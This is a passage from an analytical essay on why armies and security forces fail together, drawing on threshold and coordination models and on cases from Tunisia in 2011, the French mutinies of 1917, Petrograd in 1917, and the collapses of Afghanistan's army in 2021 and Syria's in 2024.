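Jerry Rawlings took power in Ghana with fewer than a dozen armed soldiers. The government helped him by broadcasting warnings about him and pleas not to cooperate, which made it look weak. In Moscow in 1991, by contrast, the plotters included most of the senior members of the Soviet government and had surrounded the Russian parliament. But Boris Yeltsin had reached the building and was making speeches from it, while his allies spread rumours that the coup was failing. The plotters hesitated, and the coup collapsed.

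The failed coup in Moscow is still consistent with the view of coups as battles. If the plotters had arrested Yeltsin on the first morning, he could not have given those speeches, and the coup might well have succeeded.

### When the crowd and the officers watch each other

Officers who face a popular uprising have to guess what the crowd will do as well as what other officers will do, and the crowd is guessing about them. Tyson and Smith, in *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, put both groups in one model. The regime's opponents choose whether to rebel, and its adherents, whom we can take to be its officers, choose whether to support or desert it. The regime survives if:

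w + λE > R

Here R is the share of opponents who rebel and E is the share of officers who support the regime. λ (lambda) is the officers' weight relative to the opponents', and w is the regime's strength from other sources, such as a healthy economy.

Suppose w is 0.1 and λ is 0.6. The regime can then survive a rebellion by almost 70% of its opponents if every officer stays loyal, but 10% is enough to bring it down if every officer deserts. An officer stays only if the regime's chance of survival seems high enough to make supporting it worthwhile. Officers therefore desert when they expect the regime to fall. Their desertion lowers the number of rebels needed, which encourages more people to rebel, and the regime falls as the officers expected. If they had expected it to survive, their loyalty might have kept it in power.

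A ruler can therefore influence one group through the other. Punishing rebels makes officers more loyal, because they expect a smaller rebellion. Paying officers more discourages rebels, who expect the officers to stay. Tyson and Smith find that pay is the better investment when officers have a large effect on the outcome, and punishment is better when they have a small one.

In the model, a misleading public broadcast affects officers as strongly as it affects the crowd, even though officers normally know more about the state of the regime. This is because officers need to predict what less informed people will do. A ruler therefore can't reassure officers with a private briefing while the crowd hears that the regime is finished.

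### Tunis, 14 January 2011

The sociologist Jean-Baptiste Gallopin argues that security forces turn on a ruler because of what their members expect of one another. He bases this on the day Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, who had ruled Tunisia for almost twenty-five years, flew to Saudi Arabia after a month of protests. Tunisia's regime was the first to fall in the Arab Spring. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *When Militaries Turn Against Authoritarians* (2025) recounts how Gallopin assembled an hour-by-hour record of events from media reports, interviews with key figures and a leaked 1,200-page judicial investigation.

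In Gallopin's account, when large, persistent protests make the regime's fall seem possible, officers look for clues about what their colleagues intend, often relying on scant or false information. The decisive moment comes when demonstrators are about to overwhelm the security forces and only large-scale killing would stop them. Officers want to avoid both a massacre and a fight among themselves, and none of them wants to act alone. One after another, they take the same side, either for or against the ruler.

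In *Fear, Violence, and Restraint*, Gallopin traces the start of this process in Tunis to one commander, who led an elite unit guarding the Interior Ministry. The commander sent the heads of similar units messages that were by turns cryptic, forceful and misleading. They then made their own choices, one after another, and the president lost his protection. Gallopin concludes that a mutiny by a handful of officers can sway a whole institution.

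Gallopin does not deny that Tunisian officers had grievances, but thinks they were not the main cause of the defections. An hour-by-hour record is well suited to testing this, because grievances that had lasted for years cannot by themselves explain why officers defected on a particular afternoon.

In *How Erroneous Beliefs Trigger Authoritarian Collapse*, Wolf (2024) reconstructed the same day from 206 court statements, 99 interviews, video footage and recorded phone calls, and reached a different conclusion about the security forces. The central figure is Samir Tarhouni, head of the Antiterrorism Brigade, who is almost certainly the commander Gallopin describes. At about 4:30 p.m., Tarhouni's wife, who worked at the airport, called to say the president was about to leave on his plane. Tarhouni took this to mean that the regime was collapsing, and went to the airport with a few of his men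 to arrest the president's in-laws.

According to Wolf, Ben Ali had come to the airport to see his family off, not to flee as Tarhouni believed. Senior officials tried to find out who had given Tarhouni his orders, and when they learned that nobody had, they tried to stop him. Jallal Boudriga, the head of another security force, recalled that Tarhouni tried to convince him of the president's escape, which he did not at first believe. But news of the mutiny alarmed Ben Ali's security chief, who urged the president to fly out with his family. Ben Ali left at 5:47, expecting to be back soon.

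Crowds and foreign media then concluded that Ben Ali had fled for good. Within an hour, the prime minister declared himself interim president. Ministers who might have defended Ben Ali in Tunis now risked becoming the protesters' next target if they stood by him.

Both accounts centre on expectations, and Wolf too thinks that grievances explain little about the timing. Many other Arab countries had similar grievances, and Tunisia had lived with worse repression in the 1990s. Gallopin and Wolf disagree about whether officers followed one another. Gallopin finds that a cascade among security commanders drove the president out. Wolf finds that Tarhouni set off no cascade and that the army stayed loyal to the end. In Wolf's account, politicians and the public shifted allegiance on a large scale, but only after the president's plane had taken off.

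The evidence doesn't settle this, partly because so much of it is testimony given after Ben Ali had lost. Wolf notes that many former officials later exaggerated their part in his fall. The army chief, Rachid Ammar, insisted in a court statement eleven days later that he had been loyal, which deserves some weight because it was unpopular to admit. But some scholars report that he disobeyed an order to suppress the rebel units at the airport. Judicial files quoted in Raseef22's *Ben Ali's Last Flight* also describe attacks on 13 security headquarters and many officers deliberately staying away from their posts. If those absences began before Tarhouni acted, part of the force was already failing without any message from him.

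Grievances also appear to matter to Tunisian officers. In a survey described by Good Authority, a political science site, officers who were dissatisfied with the military's political influence were more inclined to defect. The survey was conducted after the revolution, so it can't show why anyone acted as they did on 14 January. It also contradicts Gallopin less than it seems to. In Granovetter's terms, grievances help to set thresholds, and an army with many discontented officers should have more low thresholds. But two equally discontented armies can behave in opposite ways, so a study of discontent alone will miss much of what happened.

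### When everyone expects the ruler to win

The same mechanism can keep a whole force loyal. Suppose each of an army's 100 battalions has a threshold, and returns to duty if fewer others than that are refusing. The thresholds average 40, with a standard deviation of 10. Without a shock, almost every battalion obeys. If late wages make 36 refuse at once, the number drops to 34, then 29, then 14, and soon almost every battalion is back on duty. If one more battalion refuses at the start, making 37, the number rises to 38, then 43, then 61, then 98, and the ruler loses almost the whole army.

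A ruler who understands this will try to change what soldiers expect as well as what they want. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's account compares Tunis with Beijing in 1989. The first troops sent to clear Tiananmen Square were confused, and many shirked or disobeyed. After they withdrew, the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping left no doubt that he intended to crush the protest. The authorities brought in soldiers from remote regions and indoctrinated them intensively, so that all of them would expect the protesters to lose.

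The indoctrination may also have changed what those soldiers believed about the protesters, and the comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of what they expected each other to do. But if those expectations were much of the reason they obeyed, some soldiers who were privately horrified will have obeyed because they thought everyone else would. The second deployment was a success by the ruler's standard but a failure of the whole force by the public's.

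### What would count against these models

After any collapse, we can easily write down a set of thresholds that would have produced it by giving the first soldier who refused a threshold of 0, the second a threshold of 1, and so on. Granovetter admits that this is circular. If the collapse had stopped halfway, we would put a gap in the list at that point and the model would fit just as well.

Tunisia offers a possible example. In March 2010, a street vendor in Monastir killed himself in public after local officials humiliated him. Riots followed but died out. *Why Small Things Matter?* (Mekouar, 2013) contrasts this with an almost identical case in Sidi Bouzid that December, which helped set off the revolution. A missing threshold in Monastir could explain the different outcomes, but so could many ordinary differences between the two towns or changes over the nine months between the cases.

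Researchers can avoid this circularity by estimating thresholds in one place and using them to predict what happens in another. Granovetter describes how David Dozier tried this with data on when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how a woman's threshold depended on her characteristics, then predicted the outcomes in the other five. When those characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the model did worse than standard methods. When they explained more than half, it did far better, and many of its predictions were almost perfect. Granovetter still urged caution, because some of the characteristics could only have been measured after the women had made their choices.

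An equivalent test for soldiers would require estimating their thresholds before a mutiny. No army is likely to allow that, and soldiers with low thresholds have good reason to lie. Thresholds also change with the situation.

Some findings would still count against the models. In an example Granovetter takes from the sociologist Max Weber, people in a street all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain. The rain is a common cause, so their thresholds are nearly all 0 or 100%, and a threshold model adds nothing. If garrisons with no news of a mutiny refused orders as often and as soon as garrisons that had heard about it, their refusals would also suggest a common cause. A false report of a mutiny is an even better test, because it supplies the news without the mutiny. If neighbouring garrisons regularly kept obeying orders after such reports, contagion would be a poor explanation for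 refusals elsewhere.

Singh's account would be less plausible if plotters who controlled broadcasting won no more often than equally well-armed plotters who didn't. Tyson and Smith's account would be less plausible if well-informed officers routinely ignored public news they knew to be false.

Failed predictions are weaker evidence against these models, because the models imply that prediction will often fail. In Tyson and Smith's model, better public information helps an outside analyst only up to a point. Once it is very accurate, officers and opponents can coordinate on it so closely that the regime could either survive or fall given the same facts. That may well be true, but it makes the theory hard to test in the most obvious way, by checking its predictions. Wartime armies provide more evidence, because they contain many units and keep records of which soldiers deserted or surrendered,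 and when.

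## Do mutiny and surrender spread from unit to unit in wartime?

The broadest statistical evidence concerns surrender. In *Until the Bitter End*, Lehmann and Zhukov (2017) collected data on 597 battles in 82 interstate conflicts from 1939 to 2011 and asked whether soldiers surrender more readily after other soldiers have done so. They expected this because each soldier's choice depends on what the others do, as in Granovetter's threshold model.

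Each of their 1,720 observations is one army facing one opponent in one battle. For each, they recorded how many soldiers surrendered, on a logarithmic scale. They then calculated two totals of earlier surrenders in the same war, one for the same army against any opponent and one for other armies against the same opponent. They allowed older or more distant battles to count for less, using the discount rate that best fitted the data.

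When earlier surrenders by the same army were one standard deviation higher, surrenders in the current battle were 0.27 standard deviations higher. The figure was 0.24 for earlier surrenders by other armies to the same opponent. Lehmann and Zhukov's model predicts that about 69,000 Soviet soldiers would surrender in an average summer battle of the Second World War if none had surrendered earlier, and about 297,000 if 300,000 had, which is roughly the number who surrendered at Smolensk in 1941. Troops also surrendered in larger numbers if their own generals had recently surrendered.

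Lehmann and Zhukov considered ten other explanations. They controlled for the size of the battle, which side attacked, the local balance of forces, national power, type of government, conscription and whether the opponent had ratified the Geneva Conventions. They also gave each army and each war its own baseline to account for anything that stays constant through a war, as training and ideology often do. National power, type of government and conscription explained almost nothing once the model included earlier surrenders and the size of the battle.

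The most serious alternative explanation is that soldiers surrender because their army is losing. Lehmann and Zhukov tested this by using earlier deaths and injuries, instead of earlier surrenders, to predict surrender. They then tried the ratio of enemy casualties to the army's own. Neither measure clearly predicted surrender, although both estimates were very uncertain.

### Copying or a shared cause?

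These controls don't rule out causes that change during a war and aren't reflected in casualty figures. Suppose an army's fuel deliveries stop. One division surrenders after a week, another after two weeks and a third after three, because they started with different reserves. In the data this would look like contagion, even if none of the divisions had heard about the others. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because two different processes would produce the same observations.

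In 1941, German armoured forces surrounded one Soviet army after another, and many of the soldiers they captured had no way out. These encirclements could have produced a run of mass surrenders even if no news passed between the armies. Casualty ratios would not necessarily show that encirclement was the cause, because a surrounded army can lose far more soldiers as prisoners than as dead or wounded.

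Two of Lehmann and Zhukov's results make me less confident that soldiers were copying one another. If soldiers were reacting to news, recent surrenders should matter much more than old ones, but in the model that best fits the timing, they count about equally. Soldiers should also hear much more about their own army than about an ally's, but surrenders by other armies have almost as large an effect as surrenders by their own, and the margins of error overlap heavily. A strong opponent that defeats several armies in turn would produce the same pattern.

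Another result fits copying better. Earlier surrenders predicted later ones only where the opponent had ratified the Geneva Conventions, which suggests that soldiers were considering what captivity would be like. But ratification is a poor measure of what prisoners could expect. Germany had ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners of war, yet about three million Soviet soldiers died in German captivity.

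The study is therefore good evidence that surrenders cluster within wars, but weaker evidence that one surrender causes the next. To test for causation, we need to know when each unit heard about earlier refusals, and whether refusals followed the roads and railways that carried the news. Ideally, we would also find units that suffered the same hardships but had no contact with units that had already refused.

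### How far the French mutinies of 1917 reached

The French army left enough records to try to trace whether mutiny spread from unit to unit. On 16 April 1917, General Robert Nivelle launched an offensive at the Chemin des Dames, a ridge north-east of Paris, and promised to break through the German front. The attack gained little ground and caused heavy French casualties. Over the following weeks, soldiers resting behind the lines began refusing to return to the trenches.

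Historians' counts of these mutinies differ. Guy Pedroncini, who published the pioneering study in 1967, found that mutiny affected 68 of the army's 112 divisions. According to Roads to the Great War's *The French Mutinies of 1917* (2015), he classed only five of these as "profoundly affected" and six as "very seriously affected". Leonard Smith's chapter *Remobilizing the citizen-soldier through the French army mutinies of 1917* (Horne 2009) reports open resistance in nearly half of the divisions.

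André Loez counts 111 mutinies in 61 divisions. He left out about a hundred incidents from earlier counts because almost nothing is known about them, and added 27 mutinies that earlier historians had missed (Ducoulombier 2010, *Une nouvelle histoire des mutineries de 1917*). Any count is probably incomplete. Loez said in an interview that some officers overlooked mutinies in exchange for a return to obedience, so those mutinies left few traces (Manceron 2014, *Les mutineries de 1917*).

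Estimates of the number of mutineers range from 30,000–40,000 in The Independent to 59,000–88,000 in Chemin des Dames' *Questionnaire Complementaire Mutineries* (2017). A French division had about 12,000 men, so even 88,000 mutineers would be about 11% of the men in 68 divisions. More than half of the army's divisions failed by its commanders' standard, but the great majority of soldiers never joined a mutiny.

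Soldiers also refused to serve by deserting. In the five divisions that Loez studied closely, desertions doubled by mid-May and tripled by the end of the month. In one division, the 77th, 15% of the men left the front illegally.

### Following the news

An appendix to Loez (2010), *14-18, les refus de la guerre. Une histoire des mutins*, lists all 111 mutinies by date. Sixteen began in the three weeks from 29 April to 19 May, and forty-three in the nine days from 30 May to 7 June. Only ten began after the end of June.

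We would expect this acceleration if mutiny was contagious, but it isn't proof. Soldiers usually mutinied when they were ordered back to the trenches, and different divisions received those orders on different days, so the army's rota would have staggered the refusals over several weeks even if no regiment had heard about any other.

The regiments also received the same news. Nivelle lost his command on 15 May, workers went on strike in Paris, newspapers reported on the revolution in Russia, and socialists were planning an international conference in Stockholm to call for peace. Ducoulombier writes that together these events made soldiers feel that the war might end and that speaking out could help end it. On 1 June, the French prime minister rejected any compromise peace, and the government refused passports for Stockholm. Both decisions weakened that hope in every regiment at about the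 same time, so shared news may also help explain why the mutinies declined.

The routes by which news travelled are better evidence of contagion. In Loez, *Improviser l'indiscipline*, the commander of the 370th Infantry Regiment reports on 2 June that his men have been demoralised by contact with the 307th, billeted nearby, and by the passage of the 329th and 338th. They had also heard exaggerated accounts of incidents in the 17th, 109th and 141st regiments and the 21st battalion of *chasseurs* (light infantry). Loez's list confirms mutinies in six of these seven units between 26 and 31 May. The 370th began its own mutiny on 2 June.

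The 141st is not on the list. Its mutiny may have gone unrecorded, or the men of the 370th may have been responding partly to a false rumour.

Three days later, the news reached the 21st Infantry Regiment. A soldier named Redouté told investigators that the men in his camp had learned of the revolts in the 17th, 109th and 370th. He thought they had heard from artillerymen camped nearby. The men talked about it over their meal and then held a disorderly meeting. Some said they would refuse to go to the trenches only if the others did too. Redouté admitted saying that if nobody marched, he wouldn't either.

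Soldiers rarely state their thresholds so openly. Redouté had good reason to present himself as a follower, since the army was looking for ringleaders, but letters from other soldiers express the same idea. One man in the 129th wrote that he and his comrades were in no danger because they were not the only ones involved.

Some mutineers deliberately carried the movement to other units. They toured billets, arranged meetings halfway between regiments and shouted at passing troops not to go up to the front. At Villers-sur-Fère on 27 May, men from the 413th joined a riot by the 18th. Soldiers on leave also carried news by train, not all of it reliable. One letter describes men returning from 24 hours' leave with a story that revolution had broken out and the Samaritaine, a Paris department store, was on fire.

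Some soldiers joined without being persuaded. In the 85th, mutineers guarded the exits and threatened a soldier who wanted to leave. A soldier who stays because of such threats looks like another mutineer, so his presence may encourage others to refuse even though he would rather obey.

### The units that stayed out

About a third of the divisions did not mutiny. The collective refusals of May and early June occurred mostly between Soissons and Aubérive, behind the area of the failed offensive. Chemin des Dames reports that the front west of Soissons was unaffected, although Loez's list includes mutinies in rest areas farther west, at Guiscard and Canly.

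Units far from the mutinies were less likely to hear about them, but they were also farther from the offensive that had caused so much anger. Their obedience could therefore reflect a lack of contact, a lack of grievance or both.

According to Loez, French soldiers also attempted mutinies and fraternised with the enemy in 1915 and 1916, but these episodes remained isolated. In 1917, similar acts encouraged others. Most likely, the failed offensive and hopes of peace made many soldiers more willing to mutiny at the same time, and news of the first mutinies then prompted them to act. If so, both a common cause and contagion were necessary for a movement on this scale.

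Units in close contact and under the same conditions can end up behaving differently. Unrest in two Russian brigades stationed in France had become a full mutiny by May 1917, and the French moved both to La Courtine, an isolated training camp. 1914-1918-Online reports that the more conservative brigade regained its discipline there, while the other became even more unruly.

A unit's past record was not a reliable guide either. Smith studied the French Fifth Infantry Division, which fought with distinction from 1914 to 1916, became the most mutinous division in the army in 1917, and regained its elite reputation in 1918. Roads to the Great War (2020) recounts that the mutiny began on 28 May, when the division was ordered back to the trenches just as the men expected to see relatives for Pentecost.

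### Why the trenches held

The mutinies took place almost entirely in rest areas. Aspects of History's *The Mutiny of The French Army* notes that troops at the front continued to hold the line. Pedroncini explained this by arguing that the mutineers were willing to fight but rejected a certain way of fighting. Smith found earlier signs of this attitude in the Fifth Division, whose soldiers had sometimes broken off attacks they thought had no military value.

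Several cases on Loez's list support this view. On 14 May, a battalion of *chasseurs* refused to attack but still took up its position, according to a German radio message, the only source for the incident. On 11 June, the 269th Infantry Regiment went up to the line on condition that it would not have to attack.

But Loez doubts that most mutineers had such limited aims. Their most common slogan was "Down with the war!", and he thinks they acted where they did largely for practical reasons. In the trenches, the enemy was close and soldiers had to protect themselves. In a village or camp, they could gather out of their officers' sight, and they knew this was their last chance to refuse before going back. Soldiers may therefore have held the trenches because they wanted to defend France, because they had little opportunity to protest there, or both.

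The Independent suggests that most of the mutineers would have returned to the trenches if the Germans had attacked. The Germans never tested this. If The Independent is right, the French army was much more likely to fail together when ordered to attack than when ordered to defend, so no single failure distribution covered every order.

The high command tried to stop men from acting as a group. On 8 June, General Philippe Pétain, Nivelle's successor, advised officers to respond to a collective refusal by giving the order to a few named men and arresting any who disobeyed. A soldier who had felt safe in a crowd then had to refuse alone. The army also granted many men leave, which addressed a grievance and separated groups of friends. Because these measures came at about the same time as the bad news about peace, it is hard to tell which did most to end the mutinies.

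### Petrograd, February 1917

The Russian capital's garrison had collapsed much faster earlier that year. On 26 February (11 March in the Western calendar), troops fired on crowds that had been protesting over bread and the war for several days. That afternoon, a company of the Pavlovsky regiment mutinied in protest at the shooting. Officers disarmed the men, and the mutiny did not spread that day.

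The next morning, a training detachment of the Volynsky regiment refused to go out against the crowds again. The soldiers killed their commander, then marched to the nearby barracks of the Preobrazhensky and Lithuanian regiments to win over the men there. The usual estimates put the number of soldiers in revolt at about 10,000 that morning, 26,000 by the afternoon and 67,000 by the evening. By 1 March, about 170,000 had joined, nearly the whole garrison.

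The garrison had common causes of failure. Many of its soldiers were new recruits or men recovering from wounds, they lived in crowded barracks, and they all faced the prospect of shooting civilians. But these conditions changed little between that morning and evening, while the number of mutineers rose more than sixfold. The revolt also spread from one barracks to its neighbours as armed soldiers and civilians arrived in person. This is stronger evidence of contagion than the timing of the French mutinies, although some soldiers must have joined out of fear of the armed crowd.

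Even in Petrograd, the units did not all mutiny at once. A bicycle battalion held out in its barracks until 28 February, when the insurgents overcame it by force. Comparing the Pavlovsky and Volynsky mutinies also shows that much depended on whether the first mutineers could get out of their barracks and reach other soldiers.

### Comrades who hold each other in place

Friends can lead each other to disobey, and also to start obeying again. On the evening of 18 June 1917, about fifty French gunners of the 46th Artillery Regiment refused to board trucks for the front because a general had promised them rest. Loez reconstructs the next hour and a half from court records. Several gunners told their superiors that they would go if the others went. An officer threatened to send the general the names of those who stayed behind, and a sergeant told one man that some of the others were sure to go.

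A few gunners then began to put on their equipment. One, Hautot, put his on after seeing three men from his section do so. Another, Gros, tried to stop the others from giving in by tearing the packs off two men's backs and telling a man from his own part of France that he was no longer a friend. Eventually everyone boarded the trucks, Gros last. The men had first refused to board, and later boarded, out of the same concern about what their comrades would do.

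Everyday loyalty to comrades usually encourages obedience. Loez (2014), in *Between Acceptance and Refusal*, describes how First World War soldiers lived in groups of about a dozen who ate, slept and faced danger together. This gave each of them a strong sense of duty to the rest. A soldier who deserted would leave his friends to face the enemy with one man fewer.

In *Cowards and Heroes* (2003), the economists Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn report a similar pattern in the Union army of the American Civil War. They found that soldiers were less likely to desert or otherwise shirk their duty if the men in their company were similar in ethnicity, occupation and age. The make-up of the company predicted this better than soldiers' ideology or morale did.

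Theodore McLauchlin's *Desertion and Collective Action in Civil Wars* (2015) also found that, among soldiers in the Spanish Civil War, the character of a soldier's unit affected the risk of desertion beyond the effect of the soldier's own characteristics. Lehmann and Zhukov cite this work as a reason to expect fewer surrenders in volunteer armies, where relations between soldiers tend to be better. But after accounting for earlier surrenders and the size of the battle, they found no clear advantage for volunteer armies in their own data.

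Personal ties can also help a soldier leave. In *From Disaffection to Desertion* (2016), Kevin Koehler, Dorothy Ohl and Holger Albrecht draw on interviews with soldiers who had left the Syrian army. They argue that discontent was not enough for a soldier to leave, because leaving was dangerous and required help from trusted contacts. Relatives or friends outside the unit therefore provided a way to leave, though friends inside it might have been a reason to stay.

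Costa and Kahn's result is about how often soldiers deserted, not whether they deserted together. Close ties could make desertion rarer but more likely to happen in groups. A company of strangers might lose ten men one at a time over two years, while a company of neighbours might lose nobody for most of that time and then forty in one night, after the friends who had kept them there decided to go.

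## Why do whole armies sometimes collapse within days?

The French army of 1917 held its trenches throughout the mutinies, and most of its soldiers never joined one. The armies of Afghanistan in 2021 and Syria in 2024 ceased to exist. In both countries, the final offensive reached the capital less than two weeks after taking its first city.

Both armies had fought for years despite missing or worthless wages, thieving officers and heavy dependence on foreign allies. Those weaknesses made them easier to destroy, but they don't explain why so many units failed in the same two weeks.

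### How Afghanistan's forces lost their support

The fullest account of the Afghan collapse comes from the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR). Its *Collapse of the Afghan National Defense and Security Forces* (2022) calls the US decision to withdraw troops and contractors the "single most important factor". *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) lists that decision first among six short-term factors and adds eight that had built up over twenty years. The Pentagon and the State Department mostly declined to help, so SIGAR relied heavily on former Afghan officials, many of whom blame one another.

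In February 2020, the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw all its troops and contractors, in talks that did not include the Afghan government. American airstrikes fell by 78%, from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020, and almost half of the 2020 strikes came before the signing. General Sami Sadat, who commanded the army's 215th Corps, told SIGAR that after the agreement US aircraft struck only fighters shooting from within 150 metres of a checkpoint. Other fighters could wait until the aircraft left to refuel.

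The Afghan air force was too small to fill the gap. Its mechanics could do most of the maintenance on its Soviet-made helicopters, but the US had been replacing these with Black Hawks, which needed foreign contractors. Sadat said that 60% of the Black Hawks were out of action within months after the contractors left in 2021. By then the Taliban had cut many roads, so outposts all over the country depended on the same shrinking fleet for ammunition, food and medical evacuation.

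The Afghan army had supplies in its depots, but senior officials told SIGAR they didn't know what was there because contractors ran the inventory system. A resident of one district in Ghazni province recalled that soldiers there had spent a week under siege and were drinking rainwater. The soldiers held out for an hour and a half when the Taliban attacked.

Many soldiers and police had also gone months without pay. They had seen the Americans as a way to make their own government pay them, so the withdrawal made the problem look permanent.

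Meanwhile, President Ashraf Ghani kept changing commanders. By 2021 he had replaced more than half of the district police chiefs, almost all the corps commanders and the head of the army. The analyst Timor Sharan told SIGAR that the new police chiefs had no local connections, so they couldn't rally people to defend their districts.

| Date | What the government lost |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Six army bases in Baghlan province, where at least 200 soldiers surrendered, and 26 outposts and bases elsewhere after private talks |
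| 19 June | By this date, 134 of 407 districts, with the Taliban contesting another 178 |
| 6 August | The first provincial capital |
| 6–15 August | 33 of the 34 provincial capitals, including Kabul |
| 15 August | By this date, six of the army's seven corps |
| 17 August | The 215th Corps, which stopped fighting on instructions |

Independent failures could not plausibly have produced the last part of this timeline. Even if each corps had a one-in-ten chance of collapsing in any fortnight, which is very high, six or more of seven independent corps would collapse in the same fortnight only about once in 6,000 years.

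### What changed in 2021

Corruption, poor logistics and low morale had troubled the Afghan forces for most of their existence. In 2015, the Taliban captured the city of Kunduz, and the 215th Corps collapsed in Helmand. The United States sent special forces and aircraft, and the government recovered Kunduz after 15 days. In 2018, American forces intervened again when the Taliban threatened Ghazni.

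American support had therefore strengthened every Afghan unit and contained the damage when one failed. The withdrawal ended both. A garrison that gave way in 2021 was no more disgraceful than one that had given way in 2015, but there was no longer a force to retake its town.

The withdrawal was a common cause, since every unit heard about it at about the same time. But the surrenders that followed were spread over four months and sped up. The Long War Journal counted 77 districts under Taliban control in mid-April and 216 in mid-July. Garrisons with different stocks of food and ammunition would have fallen at different times even without contagion, but there is also direct evidence of contagion.

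A former senior official described one chain of events to SIGAR. The Taliban told police that the United States had already agreed to hand over their territory, which was false, and offered them forgiveness and 5,000 afghanis for the journey home. The police, unpaid for months, left. Nearby soldiers assumed that the police had made a deal and that they themselves were about to be butchered, so they ran too. A real American handover would have been a common cause of both failures, but here the police left after a false report of one, and the soldiers ran because the police had left.

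In Spin Boldak, on the Pakistani border, some police started to fight because they hadn't heard about a local surrender. According to a resident, the Taliban told them through loudspeakers that their commanders had already given up. Elsewhere, negotiators repeatedly phoned commanders or sent village elders to tell them that no reinforcements would come. Some commanders refused to speak to the negotiators.

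These negotiations also made soldiers fail in groups. In Laghman province, elders bargained separately with the commanders of seven outposts. Over ten days all seven outposts surrendered, and at least 120 soldiers and police left under safe conduct. Each commander decided for everyone in the outpost, whatever the individual soldiers thought.

The loss of one outpost could also lead directly to the loss of the next. When the Taliban captured a position, they gained its weapons, freed their own fighters to attack elsewhere and often cut a road that other garrisons needed. This put more strain on the remaining garrisons, as in the engineers' case of three pumps that have to carry the load of four. Losses would have accelerated this way even if the soldiers had no radios or phones to hear of other defeats. There is evidence of all three processes, but nobody has shown how many garrisons fell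 because of each.

### Afghan units that kept fighting

The 215th Corps, which had collapsed in 2015, was the last corps to stop fighting in 2021. It fought in Helmand for two days after Ghani fled. A resident of Takhar province said that soldiers and local militias there had held off the Taliban for 40 days before the provincial capital fell. SIGAR found that some troops fought to the last man.

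The Afghan army's commandos were its best troops, and by July 2020 they were running almost all their missions independently. But they were equipped for missions of up to 72 hours. As ordinary units weakened, corps commanders kept the commandos in the field for longer and used them to guard checkpoints. The commandos then ran short of supplies, as other units had. In June 2021, the Taliban surrounded and killed about two dozen special forces soldiers in the north, including a celebrated field commander. Better training and morale had made the commandos less likely to give up, but they still depended on the same ammunition supply as the rest of the army.

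The clearest case of a shared shock came at the very end, when Ghani left on 15 August. A helicopter squadron commander told SIGAR that he had reached Kabul the day before with 12 attack helicopters and 17 pilots, ready to defend the city. As soon as Ghani left, he said, anyone who could fly an aircraft fled to Tajikistan or Uzbekistan. The pilots had stayed through months of defeats and other people's surrenders, then left after a single event. But Ghani's departure can't explain most of the army's collapse, because six corps had already collapsed by then.

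Some accounts differ on whether the army was still trying to fight. A resident of Faizabad, in the north-east, said the city fell because the presidential palace had ordered the army not to resist. A former official in Ghor province said local forces asked for air support and were ordered to retreat instead. SIGAR treats reports of such orders cautiously because some may have been rumours, but a soldier who believed a rumour had the same reason to leave as one who had received a real order.

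### How many Afghan soldiers failed?

By the government's standard, six of the seven corps, or 86%, had failed by 15 August. The share of soldiers who had failed is much harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many soldiers there were.

The Afghan government had about 300,000 soldiers and police on its books. Khalid Payenda, its last finance minister, claimed that at least 80% of them were "ghosts", which would leave at most 60,000 real ones. Ghosts were people who had deserted, died or never existed, and whose wages somebody else collected. Other former officials said that ghosts were no longer a serious problem in the army, and by June 2021 the authorities had biometrically enrolled about 97% of defence ministry personnel. But a SIGAR audit found thousands of duplicate identity numbers in the payroll system, and a journalist told SIGAR of an official who learned shortly before the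 collapse that Kandahar city had 700 police, not 14,000.

If Payenda is even roughly right, most of the soldiers on the payroll had gradually disappeared long before August 2021. Their names stayed on the payroll, so the losses were hidden until commanders needed the men. Comparing 300,000 troops in July with none in late August therefore overstates how many people failed together.

### Syria's army before the attack

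Syria's civil war began in 2011. President Bashar al-Assad survived it with help from Russia, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, and in 2020 a ceasefire froze the front lines. On 27 November 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked west of Aleppo. They entered the city within three days, took Hama on 5 December and Homs on 7 December, and were in Damascus by 8 December.

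Reuters' *How Assad's army collapsed in Syria* describes an outpost near Idlib that should have had nine soldiers but had three, one of whom his superiors didn't trust with a gun. Farhan al-Khouli, a conscript there, said that other soldiers had bribed officers to let them go. An Iraqi militia commander knew of a platoon of 30 with only eight men present.

Khouli earned about $40 a month and sometimes spent it all on food, because the rations had often been pillaged before they arrived. The government had roughly doubled military pay in 2021, but inflation topped 100% that year. During the rebel advance, Assad offered the army another 50% raise, according to The National's *How did the Syrian army collapse so rapidly?* (2024), but this did not visibly slow the collapse. A soldier has little reason to fight for a raise if he expects the government to fall before paying it.

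The army had also lost the foreigners it depended on. Iranian advisers and their militia allies ran much of its operational command, but many of the advisers left in the spring of 2024 after Israeli air strikes. Most of Hezbollah's fighters had left by October to fight Israel in Lebanon. Russia still bombed the rebels in December, but no effective ground troops remained to take advantage of the strikes.

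| Shared cause | Afghanistan | Syria |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Unreliable for years, and months late in 2021 | Inflation had eroded it for years |
| Missing soldiers | Ghosts on the payroll for two decades | Officers had long sold leave and kept absent men's wages |
| Supply | Weak for years, desperate once roads closed and helicopters broke down | Officers had long stolen fuel and equipment |
| Allied support | US strikes fell sharply in 2020, and contractors left by June 2021 | Many Iranian advisers left in spring 2024, and most Hezbollah fighters by October |
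| Command | Ghani replaced many senior commanders from March to June 2021 | Central command worked badly once the allies had left |

Researchers disagree about which of Syria's weaknesses came first. Belhadj Klaz (2024) argues in *The Collapse of the Syrian Regime* that corruption and desertion were only consequences of control by rival intelligence services, which had dominated the army for decades and fragmented it, then used repression to make soldiers fight. New Lines Magazine's *How a Spyware App Compromised Assad's Army* proposes a more recent shared weakness, a cyberattack on soldiers that may have changed the course of the war.

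Two later studies give weight to both internal decay and the loss of allies. Niakooee and Mousavi Kordmiri (2025) attribute the speed of the collapse to a badly weakened army, falling support for Assad and a shift in the regional balance of power. *How Syria's Dynasty Collapsed* (2025) likewise cites both the corruption that had hollowed out the state and the weakening of its foreign backers.

The Syrian army had been corrupt even while it was winning, so the loss of allies better explains why it collapsed when it did. Few units had to fight a major battle during the four years of ceasefire, which hid how much that loss mattered. When Aleppo fell, soldiers everywhere could see that nobody would rescue them as Russia and Iran had before.

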